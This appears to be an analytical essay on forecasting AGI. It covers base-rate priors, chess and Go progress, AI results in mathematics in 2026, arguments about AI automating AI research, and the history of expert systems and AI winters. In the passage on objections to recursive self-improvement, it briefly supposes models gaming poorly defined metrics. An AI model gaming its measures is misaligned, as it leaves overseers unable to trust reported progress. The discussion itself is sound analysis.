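| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% | Somewhat informative |
| Other ambitious technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more strictly 1/300 | Below 8.9%, or 4.2% | Weakly informative |
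| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% | Least informative |

The reference class of mathematical conjectures has the best data. The research group AI Impacts looked at how long notable conjectures stayed open, without selecting them for difficulty, and found that an unsolved one had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in the next year. AGI might depend on a deep insight, as a proof does, but Davidson doubts that developing AGI is much like proving a conjecture, so he gives this class the least weight. The rate also reflects only human work, from before AI began to settle famous conjectures.

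The transformative class contains only two cases, the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. Two events in 10,000 years would suggest a rate of 1 in 5,000 per year. Davidson instead assumes that such an event is more likely in years when technology improves faster, which makes the rate for modern times much higher. Since AGI is only one possible transformative technology, the result is a loose upper bound for AGI. According to Davidson's summary, the same two events give a probability anywhere from 1/130 to 1/40 for 1957, depending on the assumptions.

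The class of other current ambitions serves as a consistency check. If AGI deserves a decent probability because a serious field is working on it, so does every other ambitious goal of a serious field. Davidson supposes there were ten such goals with transformative potential in 2020 and expects fewer than one to succeed every two decades. A method that predicted many more successes would assign too high a probability to all of these goals, including AGI.

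Davidson had no count of successes and failures for the reference class he trusts most, so his central estimate of 1/300 is not strictly a base rate. He calls all four of his arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three in either direction, perhaps more. Changing 1/300 by a factor of three either way gives a chance of AGI by 2036 of between 1.6% and 8.9%.

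Reviewers proposed other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply, hard business problems, and the gap between the first idea of a technology and a working version. Davidson did not work out the rates for these and was unsure what they would be. The ancient ambitions would presumably pull the estimate down, since flying to the Moon is the only clear success among his examples of them. In *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to the method, Epoch AI calls the selection of classes subjective and says it makes a very large difference to the conclusions.

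### A list made of successes

The evidence for the most important class is a list of past successes in a supplement to the report, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*. Physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force in 1930, but there was an atom bomb by 1945. Treatments for infection were mostly folklore in 1900, but most of today's classes of antibiotics were on the market by 1962. The eleven durations range from 15 years for the bomb to 148 for the spread of steam power in the United States, with a mean of 78. If AGI took about as long, the first-trial probability would be between 1/100 and 1/50.

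A list of technologies that exist includes only successes, so it will always show that such technologies get built, however many other attempts failed. This is survivorship bias, the reverse of the AI effect, which removes the successes from the record and leaves the failures. The list shows how long success took when it came, but a forecast also depends on how often attempts succeeded. Estimating that would require a list of the fields that had comparable ambitions and failed.

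*Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* acknowledges the problem and cuts its estimate by a factor of three to account for it. The cautious figure of 1/300 implies a 25% chance of success in the first century, which in effect assumes that for every field that succeeds within a hundred years, three comparable ones don't. That could be right, but it is a guess about how many fields failed.

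The supplement gives two reasons for not lowering the probability further. First, researchers would probably have given up on a hopeless project, so a field that keeps going for decades is more likely to resemble the successes. Second, most experts think AGI is feasible. The first reason is weak on its own, since people kept trying to turn lead into gold for centuries.

The list also mixes two kinds of endpoint, which has the opposite effect on the estimate. Four of the eleven entries (steam power, electrification, solar panels and the internet) end when a technology was in wide use, and they average nearly 110 years. The other seven end with a discovery or a technical achievement and average about 60. Davidson's definition of AGI is about what programs can do, so the shorter group seems the better match, and it would support a higher rate. Even the shorter durations depend on which endpoint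 the compiler chose. The entry for flight runs from before 1900 to the Moon landing and the jumbo jet in 1969, but it could have ended with the Wright brothers in 1903.

### When the clock starts and what it counts

The start date can matter a great deal, and several dates are defensible. Computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around 2000. The first general-purpose digital computer dates from 1945, and philosophers began trying to represent rational thought as a system of symbols around 1650. One could even argue that people have been trying to automate their work since society began, and start in 5000 BC. Davidson's figures for AGI by 2036 are:

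| Start date | First-trial probability of 1/50 | First-trial probability of 1/300 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 19% | 4.8% |
| 1956 | 12% | 4.2% |
| 1945 | 11% | 4.1% |
| 1650 | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| 5000 BC | 0.23% | 0.22% |

With a rate of 1/50, the choice of start date changes the answer by a factor of more than eighty. With 1/300, the choice among the three modern dates makes little difference, because a forecaster who expected a long wait learns little from a few decades of failure.

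The 5000 BC row counts every year as one attempt at AGI, whether in the Bronze Age or the age of computers, which can't be right. Davidson therefore weighted each year by how fast technology was improving, so the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 count as only 139 attempts. For a forecaster who began with 1/100, including those years lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 5.0%. Without the weighting, it would fall to 0.22%.

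Davidson also tried defining an attempt as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, instead of as a calendar year. Research fields typically grow by about 4% a year, while the number of AI papers had been growing by about 11%, so AI had between two and three times as many attempts each year as a typical field. This raises his central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%.

Counting growth in the compute behind the largest AI systems raises the probability to 15%, because compute had been growing much faster still. Starting the count in 1956 gives only about 10%, and most of the remaining increase comes from giving half the weight to a much later start date. The argument for the later date is that AGI was out of reach until developers could afford to run something with the brain's computing power for a couple of weeks.

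Davidson combined these versions into an overall estimate. He first assigned weights by intuition, giving 30% to each of the three ways of counting and 10% to AGI being impossible. He then reduced the weight of any version that implied a high probability of AGI before 2020. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

### Six more years without AGI

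The formula makes it easy to update the forecast. By the end of 2026 there will have been 70 failed years, assuming nothing before then meets Davidson's definition, and ten years will remain until the end of 2036. With N = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1 − 369/379, or 2.6%, down from 4.2%.

Most of that fall comes from the shorter time left. At the end of 2020, the chance of AGI within the next ten years was 10/373, or 2.68%. At the end of 2026, it is 10/379, or 2.64%. Under this method, the six extra years without AGI are very weak evidence against it, but a year without AGI always lowers the chance for the following year, whatever else happens.

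The formula treats 2021 to 2026, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out and language models passed Turing's test, the same as six years without progress, which seems wrong. If it counts compute instead of years, a year of heavy investment counts as several failures, which is stranger still. Davidson admits that none of his ways of counting reflects that a growing field has probably been making good progress. His combined forecast gives an 8.0% chance of AGI by 2036, which drops to 4.6% if there is no AGI by the end of 2025.

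In 2021 Davidson thought the omission made his near-term forecasts too high, because the best systems were so far from AGI that he could probably have ruled it out for the next few years. By late 2026 the omission probably makes them too low. Anyone who still uses the 2.6% should treat it as the isolated person's answer and then adjust for what AI systems have learned to do, which probably matters much more than anything in the formula.

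### Objections to the method

One objection is that "the first trial" has no clear meaning. Taken literally, a first-trial probability of 1/300 is the chance that researchers would build AGI in 1957, which was effectively zero. A forecaster could not derive the number from data on past inventions if it is supposed to describe that particular year. In practice, people start with something they can form a view about, such as a 25% chance of success within a century, and work backwards to a first-trial probability that spreads this judgment over the years.

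A related objection is that research builds on itself and some steps have to come before others, so it isn't a series of independent attempts with the same chance of success each time. Davidson accepts this and tests what happens if AGI requires several separate achievements. This makes AGI very unlikely in the early years, as it should be, but doesn't lower the forecast for 2036. With the chance of success in the first century held at about 25%, the forecast rises from 4.2% for a single achievement to 5.4% for two and 6.9% for a hundred. A version in which the steps must come in order is also within a factor of two of the simple model after about fifty years.

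He therefore replies to the critics that the inputs determine the result, not the model of repeated trials. A commenter on *grokking semi informative priors over ai timelines*, the version of Epoch AI's guide on the forum LessWrong, defends the model in the same way, saying that the result depends mostly on the first-trial probability and the reference classes.

The reply holds only if the forecaster has no idea how much remains to be done. The models with many steps agree with the simple one because they allow that only one step might have been left in 2020. Suppose instead that three independent requirements are known to be unmet after 64 years of work on each. Even Laplace's generous rule, which gives each a 20% chance of being met by 2036, gives only a 0.8% chance of meeting all three. The figure could be far higher if the requirements are not independent, or if people began working on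 them only recently. Knowing how much remains can affect the estimate more than any choice of reference class in the table above, but the method does not use this knowledge. Davidson lists the exclusion of evidence about how close AI is to AGI as a weakness, and notes that some people consider it the most important evidence.

Open Philanthropy also asked three sets of academics to comment. The economist Robin Hanson begins *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by saying that in less than ideal mathematical papers, the key assumptions are scattered and readers have to dig for them. The concern applies to the final 8%, because the 1/300 behind it depends on a factor of three that appears near the end of a supplement.

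Another reviewer objected to using a single probability. Someone who knows a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about it will both say 50%, although the second person should be much readier to change their mind and perhaps much more cautious about betting. An 8% chance of AGI likewise doesn't show how firmly the estimate is held, which matters when the forecast is supposed to guide a decision. The range of 1% to 18% helps, but Davidson set its limits by judgment too.

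He also proposed a test of the approach but had not carried it out. It would involve listing what people in 1920 thought would be important in the twentieth century, applying the method to each item, and checking whether about the right number of them arrived.

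## Arguing from games and mathematics

Davidson's isolated forecaster ignores what AI systems can do, but most people who argue about AI start from an AI victory, usually in chess or Go and, since 2026, often in mathematics. These cases are useful because they come with dates, scores and forecasts that people wrote down beforehand.

### Chess

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, published predictions for the next ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces the list. The first two predictions were that a computer would become the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Their evidence was the speed of recent progress. Programs could already design small electric motors and play a fair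 game of checkers, and several could play rudimentary chess.

Neither prediction had come true by 1968. That August, John McCarthy told David Levy, the reigning Scottish chess champion, that a program would be able to beat him within ten years. Levy bet against it and won. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997.

Douglas Hofstadter made a different mistake in the 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and want to talk about poetry. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could only play chess. Almost everyone dropped Hofstadter's assumption rather than conclude that general intelligence had arrived.

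Ratings give a fuller record than matches. A chess player's Elo rating rises with wins, and rises more for wins against strong opponents. Beginners have about 800 points, and the highest rating any human has reached is 2882. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the first complete chess program, from 1957, at about 800. It dates superhuman chess to 2006, 49 years later, when a program called Rybka reached 2902 and Kasparov stood at 2851. It doesn't use 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, because winning one short match didn't prove that Deep Blue was the better player overall. But AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* does use 1997, so even with ratings, the length of this period depends on what counts as its end.

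Chess programs improved steadily. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that they had gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades, very roughly half of it from faster hardware. On one long-running Swedish rating list, the largest jump between 1984 and 2018 equalled about four years of normal progress. It came in 2008, when the list's testers introduced faster computers and a strong new program at the same time.

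Someone who followed the ratings could have made a much better forecast than Simon and Newell did. The best programs went from about 800 in 1957 to about 2000 in 1980, a gain of 52 points a year. At that rate, they would have reached Kasparov's 2851 in 1996. Deep Blue beat him a year later, though programs running on ordinary computers took another nine years to pass his rating. Some of this accuracy is hindsight. The 1957 figure comes from a book that gives no source for it, and nobody in 1980 knew how high the champion's rating would be.

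### How steady gains look like a leap

Elo ratings predict that a player rated d points above an opponent will score, on average, a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the points available. Suppose a program gains 50 rating points a year while the human champion's rating stays the same. The table shows the program's predicted results in an eleven-game match, ignoring draws for simplicity.

| Time | Program's lead | Expected share of points | Chance of winning the match |
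|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years before the ratings are equal | −500 | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 5 years before | −250 | 19% | 1% |
| 2 years before | −100 | 36% | 17% |
| Equal ratings | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 years after | +100 | 64% | 83% |
| 5 years after | +250 | 81% | 99% |

The program improves by the same amount every year, but its chance of winning a match goes from 1% to 99% in ten years. Somebody watching only for the champion's defeat would see several decades of failure, a few years of close contests, and then a machine that no human can beat. The same can happen with any milestone that has a threshold, such as the pass mark of an exam.

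People looking at the ratings can still disagree about what a straight line means. CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a post from a technology policy centre at Princeton, used the chess record to argue that exponential growth in computing speed and algorithms can produce slower growth in performance. Some readers objected that a linear gain in Elo is an exponential gain in quality. They had a point, since under the Elo formula every 50-point gain multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.33, whatever the starting level. Grace makes the general point that progress which is slowing on one measure is always accelerating on some other. A forecaster who says that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down therefore has to name the measure and explain why it is the one that matters.

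### Go

Go has simple rules but far more possible positions than chess, so the kind of search that worked for Deep Blue did badly. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a Go enthusiast, said it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at the game, maybe longer, according to a New York Times article reprinted in the Deccan Herald. Experts thought a program would have to recognise subtle patterns, as people do. They were right, and AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind, used neural networks trained to judge positions and suggest moves. But pattern recognition turned out not to need anything like a human mind, and computers could do it well enough to beat top players within 20 years of Hut's prediction. No program had beaten a professional on even terms before October 2015. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

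This victory was also less sudden than it looked. Go players measure a difference in strength by how many stones the weaker player needs as a head start, and Grace found in 2013 that programs had been improving by about one stone a year for three decades, though unevenly. In one series of contests, the best programs' handicap dropped from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year and didn't drop at all over another three years. By 2011 the program Zen was already better than the vast majority of hobbyists. Anyone who knew this should have expected a win over a champion within years rather than a century.

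AlphaGo probably arrived ahead of the trend, though people dispute by how much. A likely reason is that individuals, pairs and university groups had written most of the earlier programs, whereas AlphaGo had a large company behind it. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* notes that the programs at one event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores, and that AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips in its match of October 2015. A performance trend also reflects the effort behind it, so it can break when somebody spends much more.

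Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates beginner-level play to before 1987 and superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. AI Impacts (2020) made similar estimates for other skills:

| Skill | Stretch of human ability | Time AI took |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 years |
| Draughts | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
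| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| Sorting photographs (ImageNet) | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

Much of the time AI took to improve at Go was spent between the level of people who barely play and that of people who have trained hard, and the typical player would improve a lot with practice. Measuring from a trained amateur would make the period much shorter, so the table doesn't show that AI usually needs decades to get from poor to excellent. Like Davidson's list of past technologies, the table also contains only successes.

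### What games have in common

In *Game Playing*, the computer scientist Epstein points out that unambiguous rules make playing to win a well-defined problem. This is one of three properties that make games unusually suitable for machines:

- The rules are fixed and complete. A program never meets a situation in which it is unclear what is allowed.
- Practice is cheap. A later version of AlphaGo learned only by playing against itself, and it won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie.
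- A machine can check the outcome. The program finds out at the end of each game whether it won, without waiting for a person to judge.

In games and mathematics, precise rules, repeatable attempts and clear results allow a program to try something, learn whether it worked and try again, millions of times. Running a hospital department is different because the rules leave gaps, nobody can replay last year with a different rota, and people may still disagree afterwards about whether a decision was good.

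### Two ways to misread a win

Treating a game win as a sign of general ability leads to timelines that are too short. A person who can become chess champion can also learn to run a business or write a letter, but a machine may win by a method that works only for the game. Deep Blue won largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, which doesn't help with writing letters. Other tasks may also lack the conditions that made the win possible. Grace warned in 2013 that easily measured qualities may improve faster than vaguer ones, especially when people use the measurements to guide their work, so records of this kind will tend to overestimate the progress we care about.

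Treating a game win as proof that AI's successes stay narrow leads to timelines that are too long. In 1997 the evidence did fit that view, and the AI effect made the view look stronger because people came to see chess as mere calculation. The view became less accurate as methods changed. Deep Blue depended heavily on hand-coded chess knowledge. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with one general algorithm, though each trained program still played only one game. People can also make other work more like games, such as by writing automatic tests for software or putting proofs in a form that computers can check.

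The record of games is most useful as evidence about tasks where machines can easily get a lot of practice and results can be checked automatically. It shows that machines can far exceed human ability at such tasks, and that they may do so without general intelligence. How much this should affect a forecast for AGI depends on how much valuable work has those properties or can acquire them. Hofstadter and Hut both went wrong because they considered how clever a task seemed instead of whether it had these properties.

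### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics now has all three properties. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, lets a computer check every step, so a model can attempt a proof, get feedback on whether it is correct and try again.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Alpöge released millions of lines of Lean with the announcement and said the proof took up more than 250,000 pages. By the next day more than 175,000 modules of the proof had passed formal checks, two of them by independent verifiers, according to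 Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). In September OpenAI had announced a solution, also found with AI, to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Both are among the seven Millennium Prize problems, chosen in 2000 as some of the hardest in mathematics.

OpenAI's release of 6 October is more useful for forecasting because it includes the number of problems the model was given. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*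 (Chen, 2026), OpenAI estimated that each result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, and warned of possible errors in results without machine-checked proofs.

If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made headway on about 9% of the problems it was given. At the rate of 1 in 170 a year that Davidson took from mathematical conjectures, settling 9% of a set of problems takes about sixteen years. The comparison is loose, since the problems in OpenAI's set were probably easier on average than notable conjectures, and some of the results are partial. But a rate based on human work is clearly no longer a guide to how fast mathematics moves. The model still couldn't solve most open problems on request, since it made no headway on the other 91%.

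Simon and Newell's prediction that a computer would prove an important new theorem has now come true, almost seventy years after they made it. How long AI took to master mathematics depends on the start date, as it did for AGI. It took about seven decades, longer than chess, counting from the first theorem-proving programs of the 1950s, but only about three years counting from 2023, when language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers.

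### From mathematics to AI research

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, thinks that the three-year climb is about to be repeated in AI research. Earlier in 2026 Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In November Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, predicted AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. The argument has four steps:

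1. Models are already extremely good at well-scoped problems with checkable answers. They are persistent, and they connect ideas from many neighbouring fields.
2. AI research contains a great many such problems. A company that changes its training recipe can measure whether training got cheaper or the model got better.
3. Solving them is worth more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, and a long list of settled conjectures only partly helps. AI companies mainly want whatever works.
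4. Better training methods improve models across the board, so AI that is good only at AI research soon leads to AI that is good at most things. Patel imagines as much progress as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6 happening in a single year.

Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Many people had already identified its main ingredient, and an AI researcher friend of Patel's argues that someone could have put it together two years earlier. A tireless system that had read everything might have done so. Patel also cites signs that AI is already speeding up AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress there on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development work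 by August, up from under 1% in February.

Toby Ord has pointed out that AI's progress in mathematics has been in proving things, and that there is very little evidence that it can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Patel accepts this but points out that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. This is a good reply about mathematics, but it leaves open whether AI research can also do without that ability.

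The strongest objection is that choosing a research direction gives slow and unclear feedback. A chess program gets a result after every game, but a company that bets on one training approach may wait months for a large run to finish, and it never learns what the other approach would have produced. A change that helps a small model may also fail to help a large one, and the only way to be sure is to train the large one. Cindy Wu makes a related criticism, which Patel discusses in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Before anyone can optimize a metric, somebody has to define one that a model can't game. Wu thinks that turning vague goals into measurable ones is most of the work of building AGI, and that Patel takes it for granted.

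Patel replies that good measures exist. While a language model trains, researchers can test how well it predicts unseen text, which is easy to check and hard to fake. They could also measure how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Advances have tended to spread beyond the task they were made for. For example, researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating text and images.

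This answers part of the objection. Predicting unseen text is a real measure with a record of success, and it is closer to a chess rating than critics allow. But a measurable result can still be expensive to get. Patel describes commissioning a study of whether data or model design had contributed more to recent progress, and estimates the bill for chips at up to perhaps $100,000. That study answered one question, whereas each of OpenAI's mathematical results took a few hours of computing. Of the three properties that games share, AI research most obviously lacks practice that takes little time or money. The transformer example also supports both sides, because the pieces were already available but a whole field of capable people took two years to see which ones mattered.

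Some of this disagreement may arise because people are forecasting different events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes an AI that can take over AI research from one that can outdo top experts at all office work, and expects the first to lead quickly to the second. Anyone who doubts that doubts Patel's fourth step, but may accept the rest. The remaining differences can be smaller than they sound. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), hosted by Patel, Ege Erdil gives around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

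### What would count as evidence

The strongest evidence for Patel's side would be AI systems that, given a fixed computing budget and a broad goal such as making training cheaper, chose their own experiments and found improvements that held up in the next large model. The evidence would be stronger still if that model also improved at tasks nobody had used as a measure. In mathematics, the equivalent would be an AI proposing a concept or conjecture that mathematicians then chose to build on. That evidence could be slow to arrive because, as Patel discussed with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson in 2026, it can take a century to find out whether a conceptual breakthrough was worthwhile.

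The sceptics' case would be stronger if AI did a growing share of research tasks but models improved no faster for a given amount of computing. That would suggest that progress was limited by deciding what to try. METR's doubling covers only well-scoped tasks, so it doesn't test this judgment. The sceptics' case would also be stronger if improvements repeatedly looked good on small models but disappeared on large ones.

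Further AI successes in games or on famous conjectures would do little to settle the debate, since both sides already expect them. Erdil, the more sceptical of the two debaters, thinks AI will be able to beat any game on the online store Steam within about a year. The number of hours of play AI needs to learn a new game would be more informative.

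## Arguing from expert systems and past disappointments

People who expect fast progress in AI usually cite games and mathematics, while those who expect a disappointment usually cite expert systems (the commercial AI programs of the 1980s) and the "AI winter" that followed, when funding and interest in the field fell.

An expert system combined a knowledge base of facts and if-then rules about one subject with an inference engine, a general program that applied them to each case. Knowledge engineers built these systems by interviewing specialists, turning the answers into rules and running the rules on test cases. When the system made a mistake, they traced it to the rules responsible and went back to the specialist. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who did most to promote the approach, insisted that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional, according to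 Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*. MYCIN, a system from Feigenbaum's group, diagnosed blood infections.

### How XCON configured a computer

The best-known expert system in business was R1, which the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to process computer orders and renamed XCON. DEC let customers choose the components of their VAX computers from about 420 options, so orders often lacked an essential part or combined parts that would not work together. Staff had to check every order and draw up assembly instructions. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote R1 after several attempts to automate the job had failed.

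XCON kept a description of the order and the layout so far in its working memory. On each cycle it picked a rule whose conditions all matched that description and carried out the rule's action. The action changed the description, so different rules applied on the next cycle. If two rules matched, XCON preferred the one written for the more specific situation. McDermott's *The Formative Years* puts a typical order at about 1,000 steps, and his *R1* (1980) reports an average of 150 milliseconds a step, which works out to about two and a half minutes an order.

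Suppose XCON is fitting circuit boards into backplanes, the racks of slots inside a computer's boxes, and the next board is a multiplexer, which connects terminals. The decision goes like this:

1. A rule checks that XCON is placing boards in a box, that the next board is a multiplexer with no panel space assigned to it, and that a backplane of the right type has enough free slots.
2. If all of this holds, the rule doesn't place the board. It tells XCON to check first whether the cabinet has enough panel space.
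3. If there isn't enough, XCON must either depart from the preferred order of boards or put all the remaining boards in another cabinet.
4. If the order includes no other cabinet, XCON adds one.

In late 1979, six experts checked XCON's work on 50 real orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten of these concerned details finer than the people doing the job normally worked out.

### What it took to keep XCON working

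The first prototype took about three person-months to build, had about 250 rules, and could handle simple orders. McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed, but five months later it had 750 rules, so the true share was at most a third. The special cases had needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task. Kahneman's curriculum team made a similar mistake when it extrapolated from its easiest chapters. McDermott still met his deadline, finishing a day and a half early.

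Polit, a DEC employee, reports in *R1 And Beyond* that XCON had about 1,000 rules when DEC took over its upkeep and 2,500 a few years later. After seven years it had 6,200, and about half of them changed every year. Some of this growth came from new products rather than gaps in the original rules, but somebody had to write the rules either way. DEC's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain the system. The company later trained maintainers with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

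XCON was still worth its cost. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, from the late 1980s, puts the savings at $25 million a year, and DEC claimed more than $40 million for XCON and a related system together. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. Even at $200,000 each, they would have cost about $12 million a year. But DEC's problem was unusually large and regular compared with those of most companies that bought expert-system software.

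### The boom and the Fifth Generation

XCON's success persuaded other companies to try expert systems. Time reported that IBM had 50 running and expected the number to double each year, and that the chemical company Du Pont had 200 and expected 2,000 by 1990. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, according to a standard textbook quoted in Muehlhauser's (2016) study of the history of AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy.

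Governments added more money. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Feigenbaum led a campaign warning that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in television and motorcycles. American firms, with government backing, set up a research consortium, and in 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its Strategic Computing Initiative. Britain and the European Community started programmes of their own. Much of this spending was a reaction to Japan's plans, so it is weak evidence of what expert systems could do. DARPA's programme also assumed that existing methods were ready for large-scale use and needed only better hardware.

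Some researchers were already worried. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a 1984 conference at which Drew McDermott of Yale, not the McDermott who invented XCON, described a worst case for the next five years. Efforts to build self-driving military vehicles, the Fifth Generation project and every startup would fail, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. Some people were already calling this scenario an "AI Winter", though Drew McDermott did not think it very likely.

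By the end of the 1980s, according to Communications of the ACM, the collapse was happening just as described. DARPA gave up on its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. Companies that had bought software to replace experts found that they had to hire new experts to maintain it. The expensive workstations built to run AI programs lost out to cheaper general-purpose machines. The collapse fell slightly short of the worst case, since several of the startups lasted until the late 1990s or beyond.

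### Why expert systems failed

Expert systems disappointed mainly because people had to write down the knowledge the systems needed. McDermott (1980) found that much of what DEC's configurers knew existed only in their heads, and that they struggled even to say how much they knew. The experts also kept learning, so a finished system immediately began to go out of date.

The programs were also brittle, failing at the edges of their rules. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, point out that such systems focused on a single task and often contained no description of where their knowledge ended. People usually notice when they reach the limit of their competence, but a program like this could carry on and give a bad answer.

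The most ambitious attempt to solve this problem was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s. Lenat planned to write down enough everyday knowledge for a program to learn the rest by reading, and estimated that this would take 2,000 person-years. Cyc now has 30 million rules, but Lenat didn't achieve his goal, partly because it proved impossible to build a single consistent body of knowledge.

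Other problems had little to do with AI. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) compares the 1980s boom with the present one and notes that expert systems often handled only a small part of a professional's work. Diagnosis, for example, takes up little of a doctor's time, so automating it didn't help doctors much. Many systems also weren't connected to the databases that companies ran on.

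Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, are a useful control for expert systems because they reached the market at about the same time and by a similar route, from academic and industrial laboratories to startups. They became standard in almost every large company, and database products such as Oracle's later added rule-based processing. This is another example of the AI effect, since part of what expert systems did survived under another name.

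### Does every AI boom end in a winter?

Garvy (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, divides the field's history into booms and says that "the booms have always been followed by busts". Garvy covers two booms between 1956 and 1996 and adopts the view that a third is now under way.

Two booms that both ended in busts make a very small reference class. Laplace's rule gives a 75% chance that the third boom will also end in a bust, but it would have given 50% before the first boom, so most of that estimate comes from the rule's starting assumption. A forecaster who began by thinking that one boom in ten ends badly, with about as much confidence as if they had seen ten booms, would now estimate 25%. Two cases are too few to show which starting point is right.

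There may not have been two AI winters. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that the AI community grew steadily through the 1970s, when the first winter is supposed to have happened. Membership of the main AI group in the Association for Computing Machinery rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, according to slides by the historian Haigh. Some governments did cut funding. The American government had stopped funding machine translation after a critical report in 1966, and the British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities after another in 1973. Whether this was a bust depends on the country and on whether one counts grants or people. The winter of the late 1980s wasn't universal either, since AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily through it.

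The class also has a selection problem. People tend to call a period a boom if it ended in a bust, and they don't name periods of steady growth. Companies such as Google and Amazon put machine learning into search and recommendations in the 2000s, and no AI winter followed, but people don't usually list those years as a boom without a bust. If people count a period as a boom partly because it ended in a bust, the 100% rate is partly true by definition.

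Garvy's rule also doesn't specify when a boom will end. The optimism of the 1950s lasted about 17 years before the cuts of 1973, and the expert-systems boom lasted less than ten. The present boom began with advances in image recognition in 2012 and has already lasted 14 years. Without a deadline, the prediction that it will end in a bust can't be proved wrong, however long the boom continues.

### Losing money and losing ability

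The lesson changes when the reference class includes other technologies. British investors lost heavily on railway shares after the mania of the 1840s, but people kept travelling on the lines. American technology shares lost more than three-quarters of their value between 2000 and 2002, while the number of internet users kept growing. In both cases investors were right that the technology would matter but wrong about prices or timing.

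These cases are open to the same objection as Davidson's list of inventions, because people remember the bubbles that left something useful behind. But they do show that a crash in investment doesn't determine what happens to the technology. Senator distinguishes three ways a boom can end. In disillusionment, which Senator thinks describes expert systems, the technology falls short of expectations and funding dries up. In realism, enthusiasm fades slowly until people know what the technology is good for. In explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations, as the internet eventually did. Senator hopes for a moderate outcome but doesn't rule out explosion for language models.

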